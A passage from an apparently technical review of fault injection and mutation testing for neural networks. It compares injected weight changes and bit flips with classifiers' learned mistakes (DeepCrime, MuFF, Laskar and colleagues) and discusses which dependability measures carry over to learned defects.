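*TensorMutation* tests more directly how predictable the traces are. Ahmed and colleagues built 25,252 pairs of models from 71 classifiers, each with an original and a copy that DeepCrime had retrained with an injected mistake. They left nine of the classifiers out of the second network's training and compared its predictions for those nine with the actual changes. The median cosine similarity was 0.227, where 1 means two changes have the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated. The overall error was still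 about as large as if the network had predicted no change.

The mistakes therefore left a faint pattern in changes to weights throughout the network. Within a single model, predictions closer to the right direction tended to reproduce more of the right mistakes, but this did not hold when Ahmed and colleagues compared one model with another. All of these models were small classifiers, so the result is weak evidence about whether a particular wrong fact or habit is confined to a small part of a large language model.

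On this evidence, learned behaviour can be partly localised, and targeted edits to weights are a reasonable approach to repair. But to use the seeding estimate, testers would also have to know what distinguishes one defect from another and be able to insert new ones of the same kind, and none of these studies shows how to do either.

### Altered weights as a check on test sets

Injected faults can be useful without resembling real ones. *MuFF*, the tool from Kim and colleagues, weakens selected weights or neurons in a trained network, and makes no attempt to copy developers' mistakes. Its purpose is to show whether a set of tests is demanding. Kim and colleagues measured this by comparing a strong test set with a deliberately weak one:

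$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\text{score of strong set} - \text{score of weak set}}{\text{score of strong set}}$$

If the strong set has a mutation score of 80% and the weak set has a score of 20%, the sensitivity is 0.75. Across four models, MuFF's average sensitivity was 25 percentage points higher than DeepCrime's and 60 points higher than DeepMutation++'s. MuFF also generated mutants 61 times faster than DeepCrime.

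The way Kim and colleagues made the weak test sets may favour MuFF. For classifiers, they kept only the inputs on which the original model was very confident. Slightly weakening the weights tends to change the least confident answers first, and the weak sets contain none of those. MuFF may therefore mainly detect whether a test set includes borderline cases. This is useful, but a model can also be confidently wrong, and a test set full of borderline cases may miss such defects.

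Random weight changes also have to be repeated many times to give a stable result. When Kim and colleagues applied the same DeepMutation++ change to the same digit classifier twice, the accuracies of the two mutants differed by 44 percentage points. MuFF keeps generating mutants until their average accuracy stabilizes.

A good score in such a test does not mean the faults are realistic. Ahmed and colleagues cite evidence that a mutant's realism is largely independent of how hard it is to kill. Testers can therefore use altered weights to choose the more demanding of two test sets, but not to estimate how many of the model's own mistakes either would find.

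### Mistakes from training and mistakes from bit flips

Laskar, Rahman and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Deep Learning Neural Network Failures*, directly compared image classifiers' own mistakes with those caused by bit flips. They expected a network's own mistakes to be close to the correct answer, such as labelling a cat as a dog, and those caused by a bit flip to be unrelated to it. They tested 30 models but compared the safety of the mistakes in only 25, which classify everyday objects from the CIFAR-100 and ImageNet datasets.

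They grouped the objects by how a self-driving car should react to them. People, vehicles, large animals and large outdoor objects belong to separate safety-critical groups, while household items and small animals are non-critical. Mistaking a boy for a girl does not harm the car's decision, but mistaking a boy for a car or a flower is critical. Mistaking a flower for a boy is not critical, because it only makes the car too cautious.

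The experiments imitated hardware faults by flipping one random bit in the output of one layer. Between about 96% and 99% of the flips left the predicted class unchanged. Among the answers that did change, an average of 37% were critical on CIFAR-100 and 26% on ImageNet. These shares were 2.3 and 4.1 times those for the models' own mistakes, which implies that about 16% of the models' own mistakes were critical on CIFAR-100 and 6% on ImageNet. The paper's headline comparison uses the low end of the range for the models' own mistakes, about 5%, and the high end of the range for faults, 40%.

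The figures are consistent with bit flips changing answers almost at random. About 30% of the ImageNet test pictures showed safety-critical objects. If a fault replaced the answer with a randomly chosen class, somewhat less than 30% of the changes would be critical, and the measured average was 26%. A model's own mistakes are much less random, because they reflect similarities it has learned. This is direct evidence that flipped bits imitate learned defects poorly, at least in these classifiers.

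Learned mistakes are less often critical than changes caused by hardware faults, but they are far more common, so hardware faults are not necessarily the greater danger. ResNet50 misclassifies 25.2% of the ImageNet pictures without any fault. If 6.3% of these mistakes are critical, the model makes a critical mistake on 1.6% of all pictures. An injected bit flip changes the answer 1.7% of the time, and if 26% of those changes are critical, it causes a critical change in 0.4% of runs. Even if every run contained a fault, the model's own critical mistakes would outnumber those from faults by almost four to one. With one fault per million runs, faults would cause about four critical changes per billion runs, compared with 16 million critical mistakes from training.

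In this comparison, Laskar and colleagues judged the models' own mistakes against the correct labels, but judged the effects of faults against the fault-free answer. If a model misclassifies a baby as a bus and a bit flip changes the answer to "baby", the run counts as a critical change even though the fault corrected the answer.

The choice of fault also limits the result, because the experiments did not corrupt weights or several activations at once, and the neutron-beam tests suggest that single flips understate the severity of real faults. The figures for individual models are also uncertain. With 3,000 injections and 1.7% of answers changed, the share of critical changes is based on only about 50 cases, so its margin of error is about 12 percentage points. Much of the variation between models could therefore be chance, though the averages over many models are more reliable.

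### Which measures carry over

Dependability engineers use several measures to describe a system, and each depends on knowing what a fault is and when it has caused a failure. The table shows what happens to four of these measures.

| Measure | For hardware faults | For learned defects |
|---|---|---|
| SDC probability | Valid for the stated fault model | Always zero when compared with a golden run |
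| Coverage | Valid for the type of fault injected | Needs a collection of real wrong answers |
| Number of remaining defects | Possible for stored weights if a clean copy exists | No agreed unit to count |
| Failure rate | Fault rate times probability of failure | Share of real requests answered wrongly, times number of requests |

The probability of silent data corruption (SDC) does not measure learned defects, because they are already present in the golden run, the fault-free run used as the reference. It is also not a useful indicator of accuracy. In tests by Laskar and colleagues, VGG16 and MobileNetV2 both classified about 71% of ImageNet pictures correctly. On those pictures, a bit flip changed the answer 3.4% of the time in VGG16 and 0.6% of the time in MobileNetV2.

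Coverage depends on what a protection checks. Checksums, range limits and checks on stored weights compare the model with its normal state, and a learned defect is part of that state. An undamaged model passes all of them even when its answer is wrong, so 99% coverage of bit flips is no evidence that they catch learned defects. A second model that reviews the answers could catch some of these errors. If it flags 600 of 1,000 known wrong answers, its coverage is 60% for mistakes of that kind. Mistakes that nobody has noticed may also be harder for the reviewer to detect, so its coverage of those may be lower.

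An operator can count the remaining corrupted weights exactly by comparing the model with a clean copy. Defective chips are harder to count. Standard test programs missed more than 60% of the defective GPUs in one of the ByteDance studies, so a seeding experiment with obvious defects would greatly underestimate how many remain. The number of learned defects depends on how one groups the model's mistakes, but a tester can still estimate how likely the next answer is to be wrong without separating one defect from another.

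A failure rate can be defined for both hardware faults and learned defects, but the rate for learned defects depends on what users ask, not on how often hardware faults occur, so injecting bit flips cannot measure it. For example, a model that answers 1,000 requests an hour and gets 1% of them wrong fails ten times an hour, or ten billion FIT.

Measuring a model's failure rate in use requires a representative sample of requests, which Goldman and Tsotsos consider implausible for many image tasks. Developers usually collect test pictures from convenient sources, and a model may do better on those than on the pictures it is given in use. Goldman and Tsotsos calculate that if the correlation between a picture's chance of being included and the model's accuracy on it is 0.1, testing half of all possible pictures is no more informative than testing a random sample of 100. They accept that random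 samples are possible in some settings, such as a single hospital that uses all the X-rays it took in a year. The operator of a language model can also draw requests at random from its own records and have people grade the answers. The resulting failure rate holds for that service as long as its users keep making the same kinds of requests.
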